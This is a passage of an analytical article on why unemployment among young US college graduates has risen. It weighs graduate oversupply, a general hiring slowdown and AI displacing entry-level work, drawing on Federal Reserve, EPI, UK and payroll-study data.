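MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says the American share has risen to 35% "since 2019", while Lichtenberg in Fortune says it reached 35% "by 2019". The first is more likely to be right, because it comes with both a starting and a finishing figure, and Lichtenberg gives only one. Lichtenberg also compares the American rise with "even sharper increases" in the eurozone, where the figures run from 2019 to 2024, and that makes sense only if the American figures cover roughly the same years. The share was therefore probably 32% in 2019 and 35% later, and the Fortune article seems to have attached the year to the wrong figure.

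In the eurozone, the share of people aged 25 to 29 with a university education rose from 39% to 45% between 2019 and 2024. This raised relative supply by 28%, twice the American increase, although the age groups differ. The larger increase explains why Oxford Economics singled out the eurozone. Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report* also mentions graduate supply only in connection with the eurozone.

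MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives Canada and the United States as examples of countries where graduate unemployment rose most between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. Overall unemployment had also risen most there. If the supply of graduates were the main cause of graduate unemployment, the eurozone should have had some of the largest increases.

In September 2025, Paul Donovan, chief economist at the bank UBS, pointed out that unemployment among young workers in the eurozone was at a record low (Ma, 2025, *Gen Z job crisis*). He used this to argue that AI was unlikely to be hurting only young Americans. The record low counts equally against the oversupply explanation, because the number of graduates grew faster in the eurozone than in the United States. The figure covers all young workers, so graduates there could still have done worse than the rest. But it suggests that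 a labor market can absorb many more graduates when employers are hiring.

### How many Americans are graduating

The number of new graduates in the United States fell for much of the period when graduate unemployment rose, although Oxford Economics' public summary refers to "increasing numbers of newly qualified graduates". The table uses counts from the National Center for Education Statistics, part of the US Department of Education. Its last column compares each year's total with the total six years earlier.

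| Academic year | Bachelor's degrees awarded | Change from previous year | Difference from six years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 2,013,086 | +1.6% | +172,705 |
| 2019–20 | 2,038,682 | +1.3% | +168,532 |
| 2020–21 | 2,066,463 | +1.4% | +171,494 |
| 2021–22 | 2,014,809 | −2.5% | +94,059 |
| 2022–23 | 1,965,343 | −2.5% | +9,229 |

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Undergraduate Degree Earners* (2025), which uses records that colleges submit, found that the number of people earning bachelor's degrees fell for a third year in 2023–24. The total was 1.9 million, the lowest since 2015–16. The Clearinghouse counts people whose highest undergraduate award that year was a bachelor's, while the official series counts degrees, so the two totals differ slightly.

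Recent graduates' unemployment rate climbed to 5.5% as the classes of 2023 and 2024 entered the job market. Each class was smaller than the one before, so growth in the number of new graduates cannot have caused the rise.

The total number of young graduates can keep growing for a while after classes start to shrink. The New York Fed counts graduates aged 22 to 27, so the total grows in any year when the class entering the group at about 22 is larger than the one leaving it, which graduated about six years earlier. The last column of the table roughly measures this growth, which was about 170,000 a year until 2020–21 and had almost stopped by 2022–23. In 2023–24 the incoming class was smaller than the one it replaced.

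This is only an approximation, because some people earn degrees later in life and others arrive from abroad with one. But on this measure, most of the growth in the number of young graduates came before their unemployment rose. Oversupply could still have played a part if the earlier growth had gone unnoticed while employers were hiring eagerly after the pandemic. It would then have made young graduates more vulnerable to a slowdown without causing one.

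The degree counts also suggest that the briefing's 35% partly reflects a fall in the number of young people without degrees. American colleges awarded 11.6 million bachelor's degrees in the six years to 2018–19 and 12.1 million in the six years to 2022–23, an increase of 3.8%. But the share rose from 32% to 35%, which means 9% more graduates per young person. The difference could come from a smaller population in that age group, from immigration or from students finishing younger. Having fewer people without degrees raises the relative supply of graduates even if the number of graduates stays the same.

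The number of new graduates has since recovered a little. About 2 million people earned a bachelor's degree in 2024–25, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Undergraduate Credential Attainment Grows as Students Complete Credentials at Younger Ages* (2026). NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports from the same research that this was a 2.8% increase, or roughly 50,000 more people than the year before. Even if none of those additional graduates had found work, they would have raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by only about half a percentage point.

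Official projections can give the misleading impression that each graduating class is larger than the last. In October 2023 the National Center for Education Statistics projected that colleges would award 2.11 million bachelor's degrees in 2022–23 and 2.17 million in 2024–25. The actual number for 2022–23 was 7% lower than projected.

Total undergraduate enrollment fell by 9% between 2013 and 2023, from 17.5 million to 15.8 million, but the fall came from two-year colleges. Most of their students are not about to receive a bachelor's degree, so the fall is weak evidence that the supply of graduates shrank.

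The supply of graduate labor can also grow without any increase in degrees, if a larger share of graduates look for work. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) found that in recent years a growing share of young graduates wanted jobs, but the share who had one did not keep up, so their unemployment rate rose faster than the overall rate.

### Computer science

The case for oversupply is much stronger in computer science. The number of people earning a bachelor's degree in computer and information sciences rose from 51,696 in 2013–14 to 112,720 in 2022–23, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. In 2022–23 it grew by 4.3%, while the total for all subjects fell by 3.0%.

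Students choose a subject years before they look for a job in it. Someone who started a computer science degree in 2019 would have graduated in 2023, after the technology industry's hiring boom had ended. Good job prospects in one year can therefore lead to a surplus of graduates four years later, even if every student chose sensibly given what was known at the time.

Young workers with computer science degrees had an unemployment rate of 7.8% in 2024, Kaymak said in the Cleveland Fed's *College Degrees and the Labor Market* (2026), citing New York Fed data. Unemployment averaged 4.2% for the half of majors most exposed to AI and 4% for the rest, and computer science seemed to account for the difference. Kaymak thought the high rate could reflect AI, but also problems specific to the technology industry.

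CBS News reported in 2025 that more students graduate in computer science and related fields than in any other major. The Clearinghouse instead found that computer science had the largest increase of any field. It accounted for only about 6% of bachelor's graduates in 2022–23.

A surplus of computer science graduates cannot explain much of the national rise in unemployment among young graduates. If computer science graduates make up 6% of young graduates and their unemployment rate had been 4% instead of 7.8%, the rate for all young graduates would have been about 0.2 percentage points lower. Including related subjects would increase that estimate, since unemployment was also above the overall average in computer engineering and information systems. But most of the two-point rise between 2019 and early 2026 must have come from elsewhere.

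Even in computing, degree counts alone don't show whether there are too many graduates or too few jobs. The number of computing graduates doubled over nine years, and employers absorbed them for most of that time. Graduates began to struggle when technology firms hired less, so weaker demand must have played a part.

### The case for a longer-running glut

Some analysts think the oversupply of graduates has been building for decades. Ed Yardeni, who runs the investment research firm Yardeni Research, argued in September 2025 that new graduates may be struggling because they now compete with so many experienced ones. The share of Americans with at least a bachelor's degree had risen from 25.6% in 2000 to 37.5%. He noted that recent graduates began to lose their advantage in unemployment around 2015, well before ChatGPT. He also thought too many students had chosen computing.

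*No Country for Young Grads* (Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, lists a "growing graduate glut" among four causes of weak entry-level hiring. The other three are AI taking over many junior tasks, a shift to leaner staffing and more cautious hiring since the pandemic, and AI speeding up these changes. The report describes the problem as structural, not cyclical, the opposite of Oxford Economics' view in January 2026. It also presents the glut as contributing alongside AI, not as an alternative explanation.

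Peter Turchin, a professor emeritus at the University of Connecticut, went further and told Fortune (2025) that there was an "overproduction of university degrees". He saw signs of it in declining college enrollment and graduate unemployment. A falling payoff from degrees would discourage students from enrolling, but lower enrollment would then reduce the surplus.

A large rise in the number of graduates does not prove that there are too many. In the 1980s and 1990s their numbers rose quickly, but their relative pay also rose because demand for them grew even faster. Yardeni's argument requires that demand has since stopped keeping pace with supply, and the Cleveland Fed paper found evidence that this happened.

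Cline and Kaymak used US survey data from 1963 to 2022 on people aged 16 to 70. They measured labor supply in hours worked and gave more weight to better-paid groups, so an hour from an experienced engineer counts for more than one from a new graduate. By this measure, graduate labor grew from 20% of non-graduate labor in the late 1960s to about 100% in recent years, which is about half of all US labor.

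Over the same period, the graduate wage premium rose from about 60% to more than 100% around 2000, then fell to about 90%. If relative demand had stayed at its 1960s level, the fivefold rise in supply would have cut the premium to about 16%, even with σ at 5. Relative demand must therefore have grown greatly over the whole period.

Almost all of that growth came before 2000. Cline and Kaymak estimate that graduates' efficiency relative to other workers doubled after 1963 but leveled off around the turn of the century. Since then, employers' demand for both kinds of workers has kept growing, but it no longer shifts steadily toward graduates. The supply of graduates has also kept growing, and their relative pay has slipped. In a later Cleveland Fed paper, *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?*, they suggest that the same mismatch may explain why young graduates'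 job-finding rate has been falling since 2000.

This supports Yardeni's view that the problem is older than generative AI, but it does much less to explain the recent rise in unemployment. The wage data stop in 2022, just as that rise began, and the premium had fallen by only about ten percentage points in two decades. Such a gradual decline could weaken graduates' position over time, but a sharp change within two or three years needs a more sudden cause.

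The leveling off also depends on the choice of σ. The lower σ is, the more a given increase in supply should reduce pay, and the more demand must have grown to prevent this. With the traditional values, the same data would imply that demand kept shifting toward graduates after 2000. Cline and Kaymak reject those values because the results are hard to believe. With σ at 1.5, graduates would have become 48 times as efficient relative to other workers since 1963. A job that took one graduate or two other workers in the 1960s would now take one graduate or 96 others.

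Even with σ at 5, the paper cannot identify exactly what changed, because its measure of efficiency combines technology with workers' skills. Technology might still favor skilled people while a degree has become a weaker sign of skill, for instance because schools now teach more of the technical skills that students once learned at college. Investment in equipment, which is supposed to favor graduates, grew about as fast after 2000 as before. The paper also assumes that workers with the same education can fully replace one another, whatever their experience, so it cannot show whether new graduates face a worse surplus than older ones.

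Employers may also have responded to the supply of graduates by asking for degrees more often. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, told Marketplace (2025) that managers now see a degree as "a minimum ticket to ride". If a company requires a degree for an office job that it once gave to high-school graduates, the number of apparent graduate jobs rises although the work is the same. This hides some of the surplus and excludes people without degrees from jobs they could once get.

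In research published in 2016, Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued that demand for mentally complex work had begun to fall after 2000, which pushed many graduates into jobs that people without degrees used to do. Kaymak cautioned in the March 2026 talk that some graduates have always worked in such jobs, so only a rise in their share would be evidence of a growing surplus. Kaymak had not seen recent figures that settled whether the trend had continued.

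Cline and Kaymak calculate that if the supply of graduates and the demand for them both keep following their trends since 2000, graduates will provide 60% of all labor by 2042 and will still earn 76% more than other workers, down from 89%.

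## How a general hiring slowdown hits new graduates

A hiring slowdown can raise graduates' unemployment rate quickly, even without layoffs or AI, whereas a surplus of graduates builds up over decades. In January 2026, Oxford Economics gave the slowdown more weight than any other explanation.

### Few hires and few layoffs

American employers hired at an unusually high rate after the pandemic and then cut back sharply. EPI calculated the figures in the table from the government's monthly survey of employers. Each rate is a share of total employment, averaged over the previous 12 months.

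| 12 months to | Monthly hires rate | Monthly separations rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 2.97% | 3.26% |
| December 2019 | 3.87% | 3.75% |
| May 2022 | 4.43% | 4.03% |
| March 2026 | 3.32% | 3.28% |

Hiring is back at the levels of 2013 and 2014, when the country was still recovering from the financial crisis. With about 158 million people on payrolls, the fall since 2019 amounts to nearly 900,000 fewer hires a month. Economists at the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) think high interest rates, business uncertainty and rising costs are holding hiring back.

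In early 2010, workers were leaving jobs faster than employers were hiring, so employment was shrinking. In the year to March 2026, the hiring and leaving rates were almost equal, and both were low. Such a low-hire, low-fire market mainly hurts "folks who need a job rather than those who are already employed", as the economist Guy Berger put it in Jill on Money's *Labor Market Slowdown*.

Much of the fall in separations since 2022 comes from workers quitting less often, according to EPI. Quits create openings. When a senior analyst leaves one bank for another, the first bank may promote a junior analyst and then hire a graduate to fill the junior post. If the senior analyst stays, the bank has no junior post to fill, even though it has not cut any jobs.

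Employment figures by age fit Berger's description. RBC found that the share of Americans aged 22 to 27 with a job peaked near 76% in 2022, then fell to about 74%. Among people aged 30 to 54, the share kept rising and reached 81%. The figures for young people include those without degrees.

### How slower hiring raises unemployment

Each month some employed people become unemployed, and some unemployed people find work. The unemployment rate is steady when these two flows are equal:

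s × (1 − u) = f × u

Solving for u gives the steady-state unemployment rate:

u = s / (s + f)

- **u** is the unemployment rate, so 1 − u is the share of the labor force with a job.
- **s** is the monthly separation rate. Here it covers only people who become unemployed, because someone who goes straight to another job never joins the unemployed. It is therefore much lower than the rate in EPI's table.
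- **f** is the job-finding rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of employed people become unemployed each month and 25% of the unemployed find work. The unemployment rate settles at 1 / (1 + 25), or 3.8%. If the job-finding rate falls to 18%, unemployment rises to 1 / (1 + 18), or 5.3%, even with no increase in layoffs. In a labor force of 1,000, about ten people a month still lose their jobs, but the average search takes five and a half months instead of four, so the number of unemployed people grows from 38 to 53.

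When hiring slows, the overall unemployment rate takes most of a year to reach its new level. A graduating class is affected at once because so many of its members are looking for work at the same time. Suppose 1,000 graduates start looking in June. If 25% of those still looking find a job each month, 178 are still unemployed after six months. If only 18% do, 304 are still unemployed.

The next table adds a third case, in which people also lose their jobs less often.

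| Illustrative case | s | f | Overall unemployment | Share of new class still looking after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hiring | 1% | 25% | 3.8% | 18% |
| Hiring slows | 1% | 18% | 5.3% | 30% |
| Hiring slows and fewer people lose jobs | 0.72% | 18% | 3.8% | 30% |

In the last case, fewer people lose their jobs, so the overall unemployment rate is the same as with normal hiring. Fewer job losses don't help new graduates, because they have no job to keep. A national unemployment rate of about 4% therefore doesn't mean that the job market is healthy for them.

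The example assumes that every job seeker has the same chance of finding work. But employers with many applicants can ask for experience, so a slowdown may reduce new graduates' chances more than average.

### Oxford Economics' case for a cyclical cause

Oxford Economics argued that American graduates were going through an ordinary downturn. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the firm thought the net rise in their unemployment rate, from 3.9% in November 2022 to about 4.9% in August 2025, did not look extreme and broadly matched what had happened to other graduates.

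The fall in recent graduates' unemployment rate from its March 2025 peak was smaller and shorter than it seemed at the time. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* puts the average for the third quarter of 2025, which includes August, at 5.3%. The rate rose to 5.7% in the fourth quarter and stayed close to that in early 2026. Unemployment among all workers hardly moved, at 4.2% in both June 2025 and early 2026, so the business cycle does not obviously explain why the graduates' rate fell and then rose. Recent graduates are a small group in a sample survey, so some of the movement may be noise.

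The firm also found that in earlier American downturns, graduate unemployment typically rose more sharply than overall unemployment. Workplace Insight reports the same finding. The pattern makes sense if new graduates depend more on hiring than other people do.

However, the pattern is hard to find in the worst downturn of recent decades. Overall unemployment rose by about five points, from under 5% in 2007 to almost 10% in mid-2010, when the rate for recent graduates was around 7%. The graduate rate could have risen more only if it had started at 2% or less, and it was 3.6% even in March 2019, when jobs were plentiful. Oxford Economics may have used a different group of graduates, or the pattern may be clearer in milder downturns.

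By early 2026, the gap between recent graduates' unemployment rate and the overall rate was the widest since the series began in 1990, according to *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*. An ordinary downturn would not be expected to produce such a wide gap.

### Comparing countries

Oxford Economics also cited evidence from abroad. Graduate unemployment had risen most in countries where overall unemployment had also risen, such as Canada and the United States, and much less in Japan and South Korea, where the job market was steadier.

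A general slowdown would produce this pattern, but comparing a handful of countries isn't enough to isolate the cause. Any other difference between North America and East Asia would fit the comparison equally well. For example, Japanese companies recruit many students before they graduate, which could keep graduate unemployment low for reasons largely unrelated to the business cycle.

Unemployed graduates count towards the overall unemployment rate, so it tends to rise when graduate unemployment does, whatever the cause. But recent graduates in the United States are too few for their difficulties to have added more than about 0.1 percentage points to the national rate. Most of the increase in US unemployment since 2022 must therefore have come from other people. This supports Oxford Economics' argument, because a problem confined to new graduates could not have weakened the whole job market.

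In South Korea the overlap is much larger. The Korea Times' *No. of unemployed college graduates hits 5-year high in Q2* (2026) reports that 481,000 of the country's 855,000 unemployed people had at least a bachelor's degree. That is 56%, so comparing unemployment among graduates of all ages with overall unemployment largely means comparing graduates with themselves.

The Korean figures also show that graduates can do worse when the wider job market is fairly steady. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of unemployed graduates was up 39,000 from a year earlier, but total unemployment was up only 11,000, so the number of unemployed people without a degree must have fallen by 28,000.

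These are headcounts, not rates, so some of the increase may reflect a growing graduate population. About a third of the unemployed graduates were outside their 20s and 30s. An official at the data ministry linked the weaker job market to the crisis in the Middle East. Still, one of the countries Oxford Economics cited as an example of stability no longer fits the pattern neatly.

### The long fall in graduates' job-finding rate

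The long fall in young graduates' job-finding rate is harder to explain by the business cycle alone. Cline and Kaymak's Cleveland Fed study of November 2025 found that the rate had been falling since about 2000, in good times as well as bad.

The two economists used the Current Population Survey from 1976 to 2025 to compare graduates aged 22 to 27 with people of the same age who had only finished high school. The survey interviews the same people in successive months, so they could see who had entered or left unemployment.

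A second method, based on how long people had been out of work, also showed graduates losing ground. If 100 people are unemployed in May, and 63 of the people unemployed in June have been looking for at least a month, then 37% of the May group have left unemployment. This method also picks up short spells without work that begin and end between two interviews.

The table gives the study's monthly entry and exit rates. The unemployment rates are calculated from the formula above, with the entry rate as s and the exit rate as f.

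| | Average, 1976–2000 | 12 months to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduates:** entry into unemployment | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Exit from unemployment | 47.0% | 37.1% |
| Implied unemployment rate | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| **High school only:** entry into unemployment | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Exit from unemployment | 41.2% | 41.5% |
| Implied unemployment rate | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Graduates become unemployed about as often as they used to, but they stay unemployed longer. These longer spells account for about one percentage point of the 1.2-point rise in their implied unemployment rate. The implied rates are only a rough guide, since they put the recent gap between the two groups at 3.7 points, while the actual gap was 2.5 points in the year to July 2025.

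People can leave unemployment by finding a job or by giving up the search. Cline and Kaymak found that the rate of giving up had followed a similar path among college and high school graduates, so it could not explain why college graduates had lost their advantage. College graduates used to find jobs faster, but by around 2019 they no longer did.

Conversable Economist attributes most of this shift to high school graduates becoming more likely to find work. But the study found that their job-finding rate was roughly stable over the long run, apart from a prolonged slump after 2008, while college graduates' rate fell.

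The business cycle alone doesn't explain the fall in college graduates' job-finding rate, which continued through the expansions of the 2000s and 2010s, when the rate should have recovered. Recessions and recoveries also change exit rates by similar amounts for college and high school graduates, so a downturn should not leave college graduates so much worse off by comparison.

AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the decline began more than 20 years before ChatGPT and the two groups' job-finding rates had met by 2019. Cline and Kaymak suggest instead that the number of graduates kept growing after relative demand for them had leveled off.

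Oxford Economics used a similar point about timing to argue against AI as the cause. The timing does make AI a less likely cause, but it doesn't support a cyclical explanation, because a cyclical shift would not last through several booms.

The long decline in the exit rate was also too slow to explain the recent rise in graduate unemployment. The exit rate fell by about ten points over roughly 25 years, or 0.4 points a year. At that pace, three years of decline would raise graduate unemployment by only about 0.15 points. The decline was steeper if measured from the peak around 2000, but even twice the effect would be small compared with the increase since 2022.

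According to the Cleveland Fed's *Young college graduates are losing one of their biggest advantages*, slower job-finding is the main reason that graduate unemployment is particularly high. This fairly describes the difference from the late 20th century, but it does not mean that the long decline in job-finding caused most of the rise in unemployment since ChatGPT appeared. Each point on Cline and Kaymak's trend line averages about half of the sample, or roughly 25 years of data, which would smooth away a sudden change in the last three years. A hiring slump or AI could have made the existing slowdown in job-finding worse.

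Conversable Economist also cautions about comparing graduates across half a century, because a much larger share of young people now go to college. Some of today's graduates would have stopped at high school in the 1970s. If they have more trouble finding work than the typical graduate of that time, graduates' average job prospects fall even if employers treat each individual as they always did.

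### Comparing graduates with young people without degrees

A general slowdown should hurt young people with and without degrees. If AI were the main cause, graduates should suffer more than non-graduates, because their work is more exposed to it. EPI measured this exposure with a score that combines several published measures and sets the average across occupations at zero. Graduates aged 22 to 27 averaged 1.00, while others their age averaged −0.61.

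Despite this large difference, unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups over the previous two to three years. Their employment rates had also changed in similar ways. EPI concluded that AI was probably not the cause of the weak job market for young graduates.

Other economists describe the two groups quite differently. RBC says unemployment among young workers without a bachelor's degree is near historic lows, while graduates have some of the highest rates on record. Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whom the blog jsr6720 quotes, found in August 2025 that unemployment had risen by 1.34 percentage points among recent graduates, compared with 0.47 points among people of the same age without a college education and 0.38 points among older graduates.

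RBC's finding about the level of unemployment is compatible with EPI's finding about its recent change. Young people without degrees can have a low unemployment rate by their own historical standards even if it has risen since 2023.

The St. Louis figures conflict more directly with EPI's, but the choice of starting year may explain much of the difference. InContext found that unemployment among young people without degrees was 3.8 percentage points higher than among recent graduates in 2006, 2.4 points higher in 2019 and 1.9 points higher in the first half of 2025. The gap had been steady since 2023, so graduates look worse in a comparison that starts in 2019 than in one that starts in 2023.

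Unemployment can rise by a similar number of percentage points in both groups even if the slowdown hit graduates harder. Suppose that graduates start with 4% unemployment and others with 6%, and that everyone's job-finding rate falls by a fifth. Under the formula, unemployment would rise by about 0.9 points for graduates and 1.4 points for the others. Graduates' job-finding rate would have to fall by about 27% for their unemployment to rise by 1.4 points too. EPI's result is therefore consistent with something, whether AI or anything else, affecting graduates in particular.

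EPI also found that the hires rate fell by 0.8 points across the economy between 2023 and 2026, but by less in the industries where young graduates tend to work. The largest drop was in leisure and hospitality, which employs 15.3% of young workers without degrees and 7.8% of young graduates.

More than half of young graduates work in private education and health services, professional and business services, or the public sector. Over those three years, employment grew by 11% in education and health and by 3.3% in the public sector, but fell by 1.8% in professional and business services.

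The information sector, which includes many technology and media companies, lost 8.5% of its jobs but employs only 2.3% of young graduates. If young graduates there lost jobs at the same rate as everyone else, that would be about 0.2% of all young graduates' jobs. A broader group of high-tech industries employs about a tenth of young graduates, but employment in that group fell by only 0.7%.

This is good evidence that the collapse of a few technology employers did not cause the national problem. It is weaker evidence about junior hiring, because the employer survey does not record the age or education of the people hired. A consulting firm that hires ten experienced people instead of ten graduates has the same hires rate.

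The industry figures are also hard to reconcile with EPI's own explanation. If hiring fell less in the industries where graduates work, a hiring slowdown should have raised unemployment less among young graduates than among other young people. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests either that employers in those industries became choosier about beginners or that there was another cause.

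EPI's figures for occupations have a similar limitation. About 85% of young graduates work in broad occupational groups where employment has grown since 2023, but one of these is services, which includes many jobs that don't require a degree. Growth there could reflect more graduates settling for such work. But EPI notes that underemployment among recent graduates was higher in 2017 than in spring 2026, so there is little sign of a dramatic shift into these jobs.

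### Entry-level hiring in the UK

Employers' hiring records would be more useful than figures for whole industries. The UK government's *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), produced with LinkedIn, comes closer to such records. It found that entry-level hiring had fallen broadly in step with hiring at all levels. The UK hiring rate in April 2026 was 14% lower than a year earlier, and it was falling in every industry LinkedIn tracked.

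The change in hiring varied widely between occupations. Hiring was falling in 30 of the 38 entry-level occupations with enough hires to measure, and growing in the other eight. It was down 29% for entry-level accountants, 28% for graphic designers and 27% for software engineers, but up 25% for retail assistants and 17% for junior sales development staff.

Beginners did not always do worse than senior staff in the same line of work:

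| Change in UK hiring from a year earlier | Entry-level | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −19% | −10% |
| Legal | −12% | −20% |
| Sales | −6% | −15% |

In finance, hiring fell at about the same rate at every level. In engineering, the gap between levels appeared only in early 2026, so it may not last.

The finding that entry-level hiring tracks the market is compatible with new graduates suffering most from a slowdown. When hiring falls by the same percentage at every level, a senior accountant who wanted to change employers can usually stay in their current job, but a graduate who misses out on a first accounting job is left without one.

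The UK brief also explains why beginners may lose out when there are many applicants. Since 2022, employers in technology, finance and professional services have found it easier to fill jobs than they did before the pandemic. Employers hiring data analysts report shortages of skills usually learned at work, such as data governance, while candidates more often know general tools such as Python and SQL. With enough applicants, an employer can wait for someone who already has the experience.

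Many of the entry-level occupations in steepest decline involve tasks that AI now does well. Oxford Economics does not treat this as proof that AI has had an effect, because these fields also have many applicants and a poor match between applicants' skills and those employers want. But it notes that the same occupations are not among the weakest for hiring across all seniority levels, so something beyond the general slump is holding back junior hiring in them.

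The LinkedIn data are a limited guide to graduate hiring because the site's members are not a representative sample of workers and entry-level jobs are not necessarily graduate jobs. The growth in retail hiring, for example, may do little to help someone with an accounting degree.

### The slow recovery of 2026

The American job market has begun to improve, which provides another test of the cyclical explanation. Employers had 7.739 million openings in October 2026, the most since May 2024. Openings made up 4.6% of all filled and unfilled jobs, up from a low of 4% in December 2025 (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Finance and professional services, where many graduates look for work, led the October increase.

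Hiring has not kept up with job openings, and more advertised jobs will not help graduates much until employers fill them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) reports that the number of hires fell by 104,000 in October to 5.365 million, or 3.4% of employment. That is barely above the 12-month average of 3.3% in March.

Recent graduates' unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026, a larger improvement than in the workforce as a whole. Because new graduates lose most when hiring slows, they should also gain most when it recovers. But the hires rate barely changed, so better hiring can explain at most part of the improvement.

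The wider recovery also seems to come more from people keeping their jobs than from job seekers finding work faster. Berger found that almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less, while the number looking for longer had not changed. If the unemployed were finding jobs much faster, long searches should have become less common too. This resembles the illustrative case in which fewer people lose their jobs but newcomers still struggle to find work.

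Berger expects the gradual improvement to continue into early 2027, although higher interest rates could later slow or reverse it. RBC expects entry-level hiring to stay low, partly because companies are preparing for an aging workforce by investing in technology. If the hires rate returned to its 2019 level of about 3.9% while recent graduates' unemployment rate stayed above 5%, weak hiring across the economy could no longer be the main explanation for their unemployment.

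## The evidence that AI is replacing junior work

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The interview, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk.

A year later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). He has since said he is "pretty sure" that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed so far, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*.

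Amodei's position has moved back and forth. In May 2026 he said automation lets people produce far more, but in June he said large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in a July essay that AI had not significantly affected the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that McCrory found unemployment had not risen faster among people whose work Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often automates. But McCrory also saw weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs.

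The five years in Amodei's forecast end in May 2030, so an unemployment rate of about 4% in late 2026 is evidence against only the early end of the forecast. Altman and Amodei both run companies that sell AI, and their impressions are no substitute for employment records.

### Why AI might affect beginners first

Companies often give beginners tasks such as checking contracts for missing clauses or fixing simple errors in code. These tasks rely on codified knowledge, which people learn from courses, textbooks and written procedures. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A senior lawyer may know which clause a particular client will refuse to accept, although nobody has written that preference down.

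Language models learn mainly from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the latest version of Stanford's payroll study, offers this as a possible reason why young workers lose out while older ones do not.

To test this, the researchers had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations that depend heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of older people grew faster where tacit knowledge matters more. The result for young people is not statistically significant once the researchers account for education, which is hard to separate from codified knowledge because colleges teach so much of it.

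Experiments, however, usually find that AI improves the work of inexperienced people most, which ought to make beginners more attractive to employers. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, explain how AI can do this and still reduce junior hiring. Suppose ten junior analysts each write ten memos a week, and AI lets each write 14. A company that still needs 100 memos then needs only about seven analysts, and even fewer if AI can write some of the memos without them.

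Two things could offset the loss. Juniors who use AI might take on work that used to go to senior staff. Clients might also order more memos if they were cheaper, and at 140 a week the company would keep all ten analysts. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, argues that economists know little about which kinds of work would see such a rise in demand (Singh, 2026, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*).

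Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for signs of these changes in job advertisements. After 2023, companies that had adopted AI became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in advertisements for junior jobs. They did not measurably replace those tasks with tasks from senior jobs.

### How the payroll study works

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, handles pay for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a sample of firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month.

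Following the same firms keeps ADP's client gains and losses from being counted as hiring and layoffs. But it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed, and the sample has few firms with under ten employees. Employment at the sampled firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as total US payroll employment.

The researchers then match each worker's job title to an occupation and each occupation to an AI exposure score. Their main score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who started from a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, judged whether AI could cut the time each task takes by at least half without making the result worse. In simplified form, the score is:

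β = (A + 0.5 × B) / N

- **β** (beta) is the occupation's exposure score, from 0 to 1.
- **A** is the number of tasks that a language model could speed up this much by itself.
- **B** is the number that would also require other software built around the model.
- **N** is the total number of tasks.

If a model could speed up eight of an occupation's 20 tasks by itself and six more with extra software, the occupation's score is (8 + 3) / 20, or 0.55.

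Finally, the researchers sort occupations into five groups by score. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, while stock clerks are in the second least exposed. The groups vary widely in number of workers. In the version of the data that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly, the most exposed fifth of occupations had 38.3% of workers in November 2022 and the least exposed fifth had 6.4%.

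About 30% of the records have no job title. Where possible, the researchers fill the gap with the same worker's title from another month. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% with this method, but by 8% when the researchers dropped the records without titles.

### What the 19% gap means

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), a shortfall called the payroll gap.

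About 57% of these young workers were in the more exposed occupations at the start. The table applies the changes to a group of 1,000.

| | More exposed | Less exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |
| June 2026 | 507 | 473 | 980 |
| June 2026, if both had grown by 10% | 627 | 473 | 1,100 |

The gap is 120 jobs, or 19% of 627. Only 63 of them existed in 2022 and have since disappeared. The other 57 would have existed if the more exposed occupations had grown like the rest.

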